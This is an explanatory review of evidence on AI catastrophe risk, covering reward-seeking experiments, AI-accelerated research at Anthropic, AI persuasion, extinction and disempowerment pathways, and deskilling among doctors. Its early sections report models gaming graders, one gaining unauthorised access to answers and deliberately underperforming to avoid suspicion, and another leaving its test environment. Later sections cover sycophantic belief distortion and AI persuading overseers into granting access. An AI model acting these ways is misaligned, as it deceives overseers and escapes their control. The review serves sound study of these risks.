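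Tests on matters as trivial as the style of quotation marks gave a similar result. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model sided with the grader more as training continued, although the trend's strength varied between tasks. Its choices between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little. Højmark and colleagues also studied gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. Beliefs about the grader shifted behaviour by an average of 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 points in versions that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests.

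These experiments are strong evidence that beliefs about rewards cause some of the behaviour, because the two copies differed only in the documents they had read. They also weaken Thorstad's hope that broader training will correct bad goals. Broad training can discourage an agent from collecting keys, because keys are useless in many environments, but a model that is good at pleasing the grader is rewarded in every environment that has one, so training doesn't correct that goal.

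The reward-seeking experiments are much weaker evidence about lasting goals. A model may seek the grader's approval for its own sake or to protect some further aim, for example by behaving in a way that keeps developers from changing it. Carlsmith and MIRI mainly fear the second motive, and the experiments do not distinguish between the two. Højmark and colleagues also treat reward-seeking as dependent on the situation, so a model might think about graders during coding tasks that resemble its training but not in ordinary conversation. The o3 snapshots had no safety training. Such training might have reduced the behaviour, or it might only have taught the model what graders of safety tests reward.

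### Signs of reward-seeking in other tests

Højmark and colleagues also describe more direct signs of reward-seeking in models from OpenAI and Anthropic. On tests for this behaviour, two snapshots of o3 wrote about their graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took final actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. Reading a model's reasoning would therefore miss some of the behaviour. Early training snapshots of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check and tailored their work to it. In its report on Claude Mythos, Anthropic describes a model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score might look suspicious.

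The case in the Mythos report resembles instrumental convergence on a very small scale, because the model treated a restriction as an obstacle to its task, and then did the same with the chance that someone would check its work.

But an agent can cheat on a task without having a goal that lasts beyond it. It may take a forbidden shortcut because training rewarded it for finishing tasks, and pursue nothing further once the task is done. A few striking cases also don't show how often models behave this way.

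Good behaviour can be just as hard to interpret, because models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. In examples the researchers selected, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 interpreted a conflict between a grader and users as a test and sided with the users. Another model also sided with the users, but its stated reason was that graders would reward that choice. This is one reason Højmark and colleagues changed models' beliefs through training instead of simply stating the grader's preference in the prompt.

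A model with a lasting unintended goal would pursue it across unrelated tasks, without any instruction or grader encouraging it, and would try to stop people from changing it. Breaking a promise to finish some code is not evidence of this pattern, and neither, on its own, is the case of the OpenAI model that left its test environment and reached Hugging Face.

Given these results, sceptics can no longer reasonably claim that models fail to do what their developers want only when they misunderstand the request. But going from breaking rules within a task to trying to take permanent control is still as large a step as Thorstad says, and Carlsmith's argument depends on that step.

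### Whether consciousness matters

VanRullen (2025), in *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk*, distinguishes consciousness, or having experiences, from intelligence, or the ability to achieve goals. The paper argues that popular stories often confuse the two by treating the moment a machine becomes conscious as the moment it becomes dangerous. If someone could add consciousness to a weak AI without changing its abilities, the AI would still be weak.

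VanRullen allows that consciousness might indirectly lower or raise the risk. It could lower the risk if a conscious AI was more likely to feel empathy and so avoid causing pain, although human history shows that conscious beings can be very dangerous. It could raise the risk if some advanced abilities, such as certain kinds of reasoning, required consciousness. Companies competing to build more capable AI would then have to make it conscious, perhaps without meaning to, but the danger would still come from the AI's abilities and goals.

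## Could AI gain decisive power, and could people stop it?

An AI with terrible goals would threaten humanity only if it could overcome people's efforts to stop it. In 2021 Carlsmith and Soares disagreed about whether people would have years to study dangerous systems before one became unstoppable, but they had little evidence. Researchers have since measured how much AI speeds up its own development and how well it persuades people.

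### The intelligence explosion

The argument for a very fast transition is a newer version of Good's idea of a machine that designs better machines. To improve an AI model, researchers think of changes, write code, run experiments and interpret the results. If AI can do this work, each improvement in AI speeds up the research that leads to the next one.

This loop might not speed up over time, because useful ideas may get harder to find faster than AI speeds up research. Suppose each 10% improvement in AI lets a company do 10% more research per month. If every improvement takes 8% more research than the one before, improvements will arrive faster and faster. If it takes 12% more, they will arrive more and more slowly, even though AI is helping.

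Thorstad, who doubts that AI would seek catastrophic amounts of power, also doubts that the self-improvement loop would run for long. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he argues that researchers find the easy ideas first, so later ones take more work. He adds that a single slow step can hold up a whole process, however fast the other steps become. He also argues that supporters of the hypothesis give little evidence that growth would last. The hypothesis requires growth to continue until AI is far beyond human ability, and a few years of rapid progress would fall well short of that.

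An example of a slow step comes from a LessWrong discussion of a post by Kwa, a researcher at METR, which tests what AI systems can do. If programmers spend half their time on work other than coding, and each piece of code still needs the same amount of that work, then making coding instantaneous would only double their output.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence on these objections comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment for the work.

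METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not be surprising. The public part of the evidence is an index that combines scores on many tests. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have risen on this index 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

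The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR offers two explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to the tests than its competitors' are.

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models is not the cause. But AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of training without human help.

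Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. Bot Mutiny reports that the missing material includes estimates of progress in algorithms, possible bottlenecks, and forecasts. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the points that Thorstad raises. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that someone who looked only at Anthropic's released models could still argue that the pace had not changed, which means the case for acceleration depends on models that the public cannot test.

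The finding is also narrower than some headlines suggested. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's estimate covers tasks with clear goals and answers. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that nobody knows how well the estimate applies to more complex work.

### How much the acceleration proves

Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the work researchers do, and Cotra (2026) estimates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the evidence Anthropic removed.

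AI improves partly because of better software and partly because of more training compute. If the two used to contribute equally, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, then software must improve three times as fast to double the total. Better software depends in turn on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. Cotra uses a simple model in which the two matter equally:

R = √(L × K)

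If the computing power available for experiments (K) stays the same, tripling the rate of software progress (R) takes nine times as much labour (L). Cotra allows for uncertainty and puts the range at four to nine times, then raises the estimate to about ten because faster research also uses up easy ideas faster. Anthropic's employees informally put the figure at about twelve.

If these estimates are even roughly right, AI is already adding a great deal of research labour, and neither diminishing returns nor bottlenecks have cancelled the benefit. This weakens the more extreme versions of Thorstad's objections. But the bottleneck in the same model is strong enough that a ninefold increase in labour produces only a threefold increase in progress.

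*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) separates the loop into three steps. Better AI does more research work, which increases the total research effort, which in turn produces better AI. METR's findings greatly strengthened Davidson's belief in the first step but had less effect on the other two. Progress sped up without faster growth in training compute, so extra labour evidently helps. However, a shortage of computing power might still cap the pace at several times today's, and some new methods may work only in larger models than anyone can yet afford to train. METR saw no major bottleneck in the next twelve months, but its reasons are among the parts of the report that Anthropic removed. Davidson concludes that an intelligence explosion has become more likely but "could still go either way".

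The AI Futures Project drew a stronger conclusion in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). It forecast that AI will probably become so good at research in 2027 that a company would prefer it to the world's best human researchers, unless developers deliberately slow down. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had put the chance of AI speeding up progress this much by November 2026 below 4%. The group's simple extrapolations now give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Most of these extend recent trends at a single company, so their agreement is weaker support for the forecast than it looks.

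The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also changed his mind that month. Earlier in 2026 he had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he wrote that he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason. Two weeks later, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Patel published, the researcher Ege Erdil predicted slower progress. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation was 2040.

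Mathematics suits AI because a computer can check a proof. It is harder to check whether an experiment was worth running, so it is harder to train AI to choose experiments well, and METR has published little evidence on this ability. Patel's forecast depends on AI's success spreading quickly to such tasks. But Erdil's forecast is reassuring only by comparison, because a one-in-five chance within about two years would leave governments very little time to prepare.

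### Whether people would recognise the warning

People would have to agree that a dangerous acceleration was happening before they could stop it. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for identifying one. Roughly, the company meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause.

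In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November Anthropic said it had met the threshold for accelerated progress, basing this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed.

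In this case people did set a threshold in advance, and outsiders checked it. But they may have been months late in recognising that Anthropic had crossed it, and such a delay would matter more if the pace kept increasing. Crossing the threshold also doesn't automatically make other companies halt, and they might be close to the same point.

### Why ability is not yet power

An AI that could out-think every scientist would still need computing power, money, materials and control of machines. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore treat capability as only one of six conditions for an existential catastrophe caused by an AI acting on its own. The others are autonomy, access to outside systems, persistence, strategic competence and weak safeguards. In their view, even all six together would not guarantee one.

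People now control much of what such an AI would need. They own the data centres, decide which accounts and equipment each system can use, and do physical work that machines cannot. This control is an obstacle, but it can weaken. A company that lets AI manage its finances and order its supplies gives the AI resources and access it would otherwise have to steal. Each such decision may be sensible on its own, as in the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

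Sienicki and Sienicki express the relation between what AI can do and what people can prevent as a gap:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

C_AI is the ability of AI systems to affect the world at time t, and C_control is the combined ability of developers, governments and other institutions to understand, restrain and interrupt them. There is no common scale for the two, so the formula is shorthand and cannot produce a forecast. A growing gap might be harmless if safeguards were much stronger than necessary at the start, and the gap might already be dangerous even if it isn't changing.

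Under the formula, METR's estimate matters even to someone who doubts that AI will explode in ability, because if AI improves twice as fast, institutions have half as long to prepare for any given level of ability. AI might also speed up work on safety, but only if developers use it for that. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped that check partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion.

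### Whether AI could talk people into helping

An AI could get resources and access by persuading people to provide them. Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism about control depends on the assumption that AI will have little advantage over trained people at persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues have since compared AI with some very skilled persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), although they tested persuasion on political opinions and donations to charity.

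In the experiments on opinions, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with an AI or a person who argued for it, and then rated it again. AI moved participants 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters did. The debaters included four world champions, chose the topics themselves and had about eight hours of paid preparation. AI also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and canvassers by 7 pence.

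AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come mainly from how much information it can provide. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues made AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

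These participants had agreed to discuss the topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built one and recruited 3,160 American voters, who spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

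The covert campaign changed support for a monthly payment of $1,500 by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero. The open conversation changed it by 21 points. On a broader three-question scale, the effects were 0.034 and 0.36 standard deviations.

One reason for the difference is that 40% of people in the covert group never had a conversation in which the chatbot mentioned basic income, even though Velez and colleagues had added economic news and suggested topics to the platform to encourage such conversations. But this explains only part of the difference. If the campaign had no effect on the people who never encountered it, its effect on the others was about 0.034 ÷ 0.6, or 0.06 standard deviations. That is still only a sixth of the effect of one open conversation, so a few passing remarks seem much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

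The experiment by Velez and colleagues is good evidence against the fear that a company could easily and secretly change a whole nation's opinions through everyday conversations. It is less relevant to an AI takeover, because an AI that wanted more access might need to convince only a few engineers or officials, who would already be discussing the decision with it. The effect fades over months, but that would matter little, because these people would have to stay convinced only until they granted the access.

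Unlike the participants, overseers can also expect manipulation, consult colleagues and require more than one person's approval. The results of Hackenburg and colleagues suggest limiting how much an AI can write, and how fast, as a simple precaution when it argues for more power. Neither team asked anyone to break a rule or give up more than a pound, so their work didn't test whether AI can win over a trained and suspicious overseer.

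### Why extinction needs a longer argument

Even if an AI gained enough power to cause a disaster, humanity could survive it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* counts several million deaths as a catastrophe, but more than eight billion people are alive. A disaster that killed 99.99% of them would leave at least 800,000 survivors, scattered over several continents.

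In a 2025 report, researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation, examined whether AI could cause human extinction. They found this possible but extremely difficult, according to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*. They thought nuclear war and climate change were unlikely to kill everyone, and saw pandemics as a greater threat. Michael Vermeer, one of the researchers, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that pandemics and nuclear war seem more real and tangible to him than AI doom.

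The RAND researchers concluded that AI would have to meet four conditions to cause human extinction: it would have to have extinction as an objective, control key physical systems, be able to persuade people to help or keep them from noticing, and be able to keep running without human maintenance. The last condition matters because the early stages of a disaster would probably leave survivors, and the collapse of society could disable the AI before the AI reached them.

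Critch and Krueger would reject the first condition, because AI that transformed the Earth could kill people without aiming to. MIRI would add that a superintelligence might find methods that no human analyst has considered. That possibility is hard to rule out, which is one reason RAND's conclusion does not prove safety. It is also hard to assess, because the methods are unknown and nobody has built such an AI. Anyone who thinks extinction is likely, not just possible, has to rely heavily on one of these two arguments.

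Sienicki and Sienicki list the steps that an argument for extinction would have to support. An initial failure must have serious effects in the world, spread widely and continue despite attempts to intervene. It must then become a civilisation-wide catastrophe, and every effort to preserve or rebuild what remains must fail. Each step needs its own evidence, although the steps may overlap and some disasters could begin partway through.

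However, a long series of barriers may still be unsafe if the barriers can fail for the same reason. If two barriers each have a one-in-ten chance of failing and are independent, both will fail one time in a hundred. If both depend on the same electricity supply, the chance of both failing could be close to one in ten. Sienicki and Sienicki note that the institutions and infrastructure that prevent a disaster may also be the ones people need to recover from it.

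### Barriers that protect lives but not power

Permanent disempowerment does not require anyone to die, so it could bypass several of the barriers to extinction.

| Barrier | Against extinction | Against permanent disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| People live in many scattered places | Strong, because a disaster has to reach all of them | Almost none, because survivors may have no influence |
| Some communities can live without modern technology | Helps them survive a collapse | Almost none, unless they can also stay independent of AI |
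| AI needs human workers | Gives AI a reason to keep people alive | Works only if the workers can refuse to cooperate |
| People keep the skills and supplies to rebuild | Helps small groups recover | Helps only if AI leaves them free to use them |
| People can overrule or replace AI systems | Helps if they act before a disaster spreads | The main protection |

The need for human workers is the least certain of these barriers. A general strike could be very effective against an AI that needed people to run power stations or make chips. But workers who depended on AI for food or wages might be unable to keep striking, and an AI could reward those who kept working. Human rulers have often depended on people who had little say in how they were governed. Once machines could do the work, this barrier would no longer protect people from either outcome.

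Disempowerment might also cause less alarm. A deadly accident gives people an obvious reason to shut a system down, as they might after the disaster Carlsmith imagined in his exchange with Soares. If AI ran hospitals and governments well, people would have few such reasons. To stay able to overrule it, they would have to maintain the necessary institutions and skills through years when they seldom wanted to use them.

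## Is there evidence that AI is eroding human capacities and purpose?

People can overrule AI only if they keep the skills and judgement to do so, and writers such as Eisikovits and Krook predict that they will lose both. Researchers can test parts of this prediction. If it is right, people should get worse at tasks they hand over to AI, let it make judgements they would once have made themselves, find less purpose in life when it does their work better, and think less of being human. Researchers have measured what people can do without AI, but their evidence about purpose comes mostly from asking people how they expect AI to affect everyone.

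### Doctors' skills with and without AI

Colonoscopy is one of the few kinds of skilled work in which researchers have measured performance before and after people began using AI. A doctor searches the bowel with a camera, and an AI program can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of skill is the adenoma detection rate, which is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer). Higher rates mean that fewer patients later develop bowel cancer or die of it.

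In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. They looked only at examinations done without AI, and compared the three months before the centres introduced it with the three months after. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth.

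A fall of that size matters to patients, but AI may not have caused all of it. The study was not a randomised trial, so the season, other changes at the centres or a different mix of patients might have contributed. The link with AI remained when Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for other factors. There is also a plausible mechanism, since Troya and colleagues had earlier found that doctors' eyes travelled less across the screen when they used AI.

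*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial with a different result. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They measured the share of examinations in which a doctor found a growth at least 5 millimetres across. The researchers had expected the doctors to learn from the AI and keep the improvement.

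| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more growths with AI. Neither group's detection rate after using AI differed from its starting rate by more than chance could explain. Six of the 13 doctors got worse between the first and last phases, five got better and two stayed about the same.

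The trial does not refute the Polish study, because Budzyń and colleagues tested doctors who were still using AI on other patients, while Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors who had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary and fade once people work without AI. If so, it could still persist in a hospital that never stops using AI. The experienced Norwegian doctors also gained nothing from AI, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

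The trial was too small to rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with anything from a fall of roughly five percentage points to a rise of about two. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The mix of patients also changed, which could have greatly affected the results. Doctors found growths in more than half of the patients monitored because of earlier growths or cancer, but in only about 15% of those with inflammatory bowel disease.

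A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which Pedersen and colleagues discuss, also found no decline in doctors' performance in examinations without AI. Doctors who were already good at detection improved faster after AI arrived. But doctors tend to improve with practice over three years, which could hide a loss of skill. Together, the studies make it plausible that AI caused a sizeable short-term loss in Poland, but none of them shows a lasting one.

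AI can also help doctors detect more growths, as many randomised trials have found. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, a review of this research, notes that the gain is mainly in very small growths and that nobody yet knows whether it prevents deaths. A patient might therefore be better off with a doctor who has lost some skill but uses AI than with a more skilled doctor working alone. In Norway, however, the benefit came from having the tool, and doctors did not clearly keep that benefit when working without it.

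We can learn little from these results about people who learn a skill with AI from the start. Even the less experienced Norwegian doctors had each done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial. In Elon University's *Elon/AAC&U national survey* of American college and university staff, 95% feared that students would rely on AI too much, but the sample was not scientific and the figure does not measure what students have learned. Vallor's concern about carers who never learn to handle difficult cases is also about beginners, so studies of established professionals cannot settle it.

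### Handing over judgement

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) worry less about lost skills than about people forming false beliefs, making moral judgements that are not really their own, or acting against their values. They imagine someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might convince this person that the forest is only scrubland, pressure them into putting the economy first, or draft a public comment for them that doesn't say what they think.

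Sharma and colleagues, two of whom worked at Anthropic, studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, the company's chatbot, from between 12 and 19 December 2025. One AI model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Another rated the rest for their potential to cause each kind of harm, from none to severe. The researchers mainly measured potential because they could rarely tell from a transcript what people valued or what they did next.

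The most common severe problem was a potential to distort beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The AI usually did this by agreeing too readily, and less often by making things up. In some conversations it assured people that technical glitches and coincidences proved a conspiracy against them. Severe cases of people handing moral judgements or personal decisions to the AI were rarer, but each occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations.

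The rates depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three harms, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all use. Some people repeatedly asked Claude to write romantic messages and sent them almost unchanged. Claude also told them how many hours to wait before replying.

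Sharma and colleagues found signs that people had acted on distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that they had acted against their values in 0.018%. One sign was regret, such as users saying "it wasn't me" about a message they had sent. These figures are probably too low, since people who regret taking a chatbot's advice may never return to tell it.

A rate per conversation can also make a problem look smaller than it is. At two conversations a day, an average user would have one about every two years that had severe potential to distort their beliefs, and these conversations are probably concentrated among a minority of users. The exact rates are also uncertain. Sharma and colleagues found that more than 95% of the AI's ratings were within one level of human ratings, but the scale has only four levels, so a model could meet that standard and still often rate moderate cases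 as severe.

The analysis does not establish that AI caused people to defer. Users often sought out the distortion and built on it, and about one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example because of a crisis. Someone who lets a chatbot script a romance might otherwise have relied on a friend or a horoscope. But a chatbot is always available, and companies have a commercial reason to make it agreeable. Users also rated the worrying conversations more favorably than usual, so developers who train models on such ratings could unintentionally encourage the problem.

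Among conversations that users submitted as feedback, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether the AI had changed, people had come to trust it more, or different people were sending feedback. Researchers also cannot tell from single conversations whether anyone's judgement declined over the years. A user who writes "I should have listened to my own intuition" evidently still has some intuition. Krook predicts a deeper loss, in which people could no longer tell that the advice was wrong.

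Surveys show that people take important questions to AI. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* found that, among Americans who use AI as a companion, 67% had sought health or lifestyle advice from it and 11% had used it to explore how to vote. People who ask AI for advice do not necessarily defer to it. In *Human Purpose in Peril*, Rainie and Anderson (2026) surveyed 1,505 American adults, including 1,163 users of chatbots and similar AI. Two-thirds of the users said they checked AI's answers against other sources, although 39% felt they were coming to depend on it too much instead of thinking for themselves.

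### Purpose and work

Many people would lose a lot if AI made their work pointless. *The Meaning of Work in the AI Age* (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026) found that 70% of American workers considered paid work extremely or very important to their sense of meaning and purpose, and 64% said the same about their identity. Among all adults, 65% agreed that people would lose purpose and dignity if AI took some of the meaning out of work. That agreement shows how much people value meaningful work, but it is not evidence that AI is making work less meaningful, because the question assumed that effect.

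When Rainie and Anderson asked more directly, 64% of people chose the statement that AI would undermine purpose by replacing humans in most tasks, and 36% chose the statement that AI would free people from routine tasks and let them find greater purpose. These were the only two options, and neither allowed for both effects. When the Imagining the Digital Future Center asked recent users of AI whether it would make a meaningful life easier or harder for workers within five years, 30% said easier, 30% said harder and 33% expected both equally.

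People are much more positive about what AI has done for them so far. Among the users Rainie and Anderson surveyed, 52% said AI had improved their motivation to learn new skills and 5% said it had worsened it. For critical thinking, the figures were 42% and 8%. In MIT Media Lab's *State of AI & Human Flourishing 2026* (2026), a survey of 1,025 Americans, 79% said AI had been a positive influence on their lives overall and about 4% said it had been negative.

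Yet 55% of the adults in Rainie and Anderson's survey were not confident that other people would keep their ability to think critically. A year earlier, the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2025) found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good to people's capacity and willingness to think deeply, and 14% expected more good than harm.

Several things could explain why people are more worried about others than about themselves. They may be thinking of far more capable AI than they use now. People who dislike AI may avoid it, and so have no good or bad effects to report. Users may flatter themselves, though 51% admitted to being lazy or taking shortcuts with AI at least some of the time. In any case, people's reports about their own abilities are weak evidence. A doctor whose detection rate has fallen by a fifth might not notice, because nobody sees the growths the doctor misses.

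These surveys are also an early test of Yampolskiy's ikigai risk, which would arise once AI did everything better than people. Most workers still do their own jobs with AI's help. Mathematicians would be better to study, because AI has advanced especially quickly in their field. Researchers could ask whether mathematicians still choose problems that AI could solve sooner, whether they enjoy understanding a machine's proof as much as finding their own, and whether students still want to enter the field. The popularity of chess suggests that some people would carry on happily, although few chess players ever believed that the world needed them to win.

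Grey and Segerie suggested that people might find new purposes by working with AI. However, Verasight's *Nearly half doubt a sense of purpose found with AI*, a March 2026 poll of 1,000 Americans, found that 22% agreed that a sense of purpose they had clarified with AI would still feel like their own, while 45% disagreed. Respondents were guessing about a hypothetical situation, and their answers could change as people get used to AI.

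The hope that AI will free time for more worthwhile activities is also mostly a forecast. But AI already seems to support at least one such activity, since 77% of the users in Rainie and Anderson's survey used it to learn things informally. Present users do not report a large loss of purpose, but no one knows whether they would if AI took over their work entirely.

### Feeling inferior to machines

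Anders's idea of Promethean shame implies that people who see machines as superior will feel worse about themselves. Rainie and Anderson's survey provides a rough check. Among users, 56% thought AI models were smarter than themselves, up from 49% in early 2025. But only 7% said they felt obsolete very often or always when they thought about AI, and only 5% felt useless that often. 37% of users said AI had improved their self-confidence, and 7% said it had worsened it.

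This gives some support to Cambria and colleagues' view that people can stop being the most intelligent beings they know without losing their self-respect. The survey may have missed some people who feel ashamed, because those who feel humiliated by AI have a good reason not to use it. These figures also would not include occasional feelings of being obsolete.

Experts are more pessimistic about the future. For *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age*, Anderson and Rainie (2026) invited more than 4,000 specialists in technology and related fields to answer questions in the winter of 2025–26, and 386 did. Of these, 82% expected AI to play a significantly larger role in people's lives within ten years. They worried most about people losing control over their own decisions. While 45% thought people would be only a little resilient to such change, or not at all, about half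 expected them to be at least somewhat resilient.

The respondents disagreed about what to fear. Roger Spitz warned of "superstupidity", in which people depend dangerously on systems they don't understand, while Adam Thierer expected humanity to rise to the challenge as it had before. The 386 respondents were not a random sample, and people with strong views may have been more likely to reply. Some questions were also very broad. More than half of the respondents expected AI to "influence, guide or control" most or nearly all human activities and decisions, but a weather forecast influences people's decisions without controlling them. About a quarter of the essay writers who answered a question about their own use of AI had used it to help with their responses.

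Young people are worth studying because they are forming their habits while AI spreads. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. About a third had used AI as a companion, and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness.

Gallup's researchers say they cannot tell whether loneliness leads young people to AI, AI affects their social lives, or something else explains both. Other results suggest that AI has not replaced human friends for most young people. About 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship, and in most countries young people were more likely to rate the quality of their AI companionship as medium than as high or low. To find out what causes the loneliness, researchers would need to follow the same people over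 time and, ideally, offer an AI companion to a random selection of them.

### From a lost skill to a change in what people are

If further studies confirm the Polish result, they would show that doctors who use AI get worse at finding growths without it. To conclude that AI is changing what human beings are, someone would also have to show that the loss extends from narrow skills to broad ones such as judgement, affects most of humanity, and is irreversible. They would then have to argue that the lost abilities are so important to human life that losing them changes what people are, and no measurement can establish that.

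The strongest argument that the loss could be permanent depends on what happens over more than one generation. Children born in 2050 will presumably have the same potential to learn as children born today, but they will need someone to teach them. If every new doctor trained with AI from the start, nobody would be left to teach the skill of finding growths unaided in person once the doctors who had it retired. Doctors could still relearn it from books and recordings, though slowly. Critical thinking might be harder to restore than a medical skill, because people who had lost it might not see the need.

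Slow losses are also easy to miss. If doctors' unaided detection rate fell by half a percentage point a year, it would drop by ten points in 20 years, but a three-month study would almost certainly not detect the decline. Pedersen and colleagues designed their trial to detect a difference of five points. Detecting a difference of one point would take about 25 times as many examinations, because halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number required.

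A study that could narrow the gap in the evidence would last at least ten years and introduce AI to hospitals or schools at different times, in random order. Researchers would regularly test how well people performed without AI, both on tasks they had handed over to it and on unfamiliar problems that called for judgement. Each time, they would also ask about purpose and loneliness. Some participants would work without AI for several months, so that researchers could see how quickly any lost abilities returned. Most importantly, the study would include beginners who had always used AI and the students they later taught.

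Krook's claim of an irrevocable decline would look weak, at least for the skills in the study, if unaided skills returned within weeks. It would look much stronger if beginners trained with AI never reached the old standard, even after long practice without it.

Such a study needs people who have not yet started using AI, and they are becoming harder to find. In Rainie and Anderson's survey, 65% of American adults had used a chatbot or similar AI in the previous week, up from 52% in early 2025. Hospitals would also need a good reason to withhold a tool that might help their patients.

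## What reviews of the literature have concluded

Several groups of scholars have reviewed the research on AI catastrophe, and their conclusions range from "cause for serious concern" to "wishful worries". They differ partly because some considered only journal articles, while others drew on experiments, reports and interviews. They also disagree about how much weight to give arguments that predict an event nobody has ever observed.

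### Two early reviews

*The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence* (McLean, Read and colleagues, 2021) is the earliest review. It is a systematic review, in which reviewers publish their search terms and selection rules so that others can repeat the search. In August 2020, McLean, Read and colleagues searched three databases for work on AI of human-level intelligence or above and found 136 records. After removing duplicates and unsuitable articles, and adding five found through bibliographies, they had 16.

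Half of the 16 articles were philosophical discussions. Five used mathematical models, two examined existing laws and standards, and one surveyed people's attitudes. McLean and colleagues sorted the dangers into six categories, including AI that escapes its owners' control, AI with unsafe goals, and unsafe AI that developers build in a race to be first. The categories show what researchers had worried about, but not how likely any of it was. Thirteen of the articles described no particular system. Formal risk assessment usually starts from a system's tasks and goals, so McLean and colleagues doubted that anyone could forecast the dangers accurately without clearer descriptions.

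McLean and colleagues assumed that someone would build human-level AI, so their review is not evidence about whether anyone will. They also excluded books, conference papers and preprints (papers posted before peer review), although computer scientists publish much of their new research in those forms. They therefore left out Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Ord's *The Precipice* and Critch and Krueger's ARCHES. They had good grounds for saying that peer-reviewed work was scarce, but they did not assess the arguments in the works they excluded.

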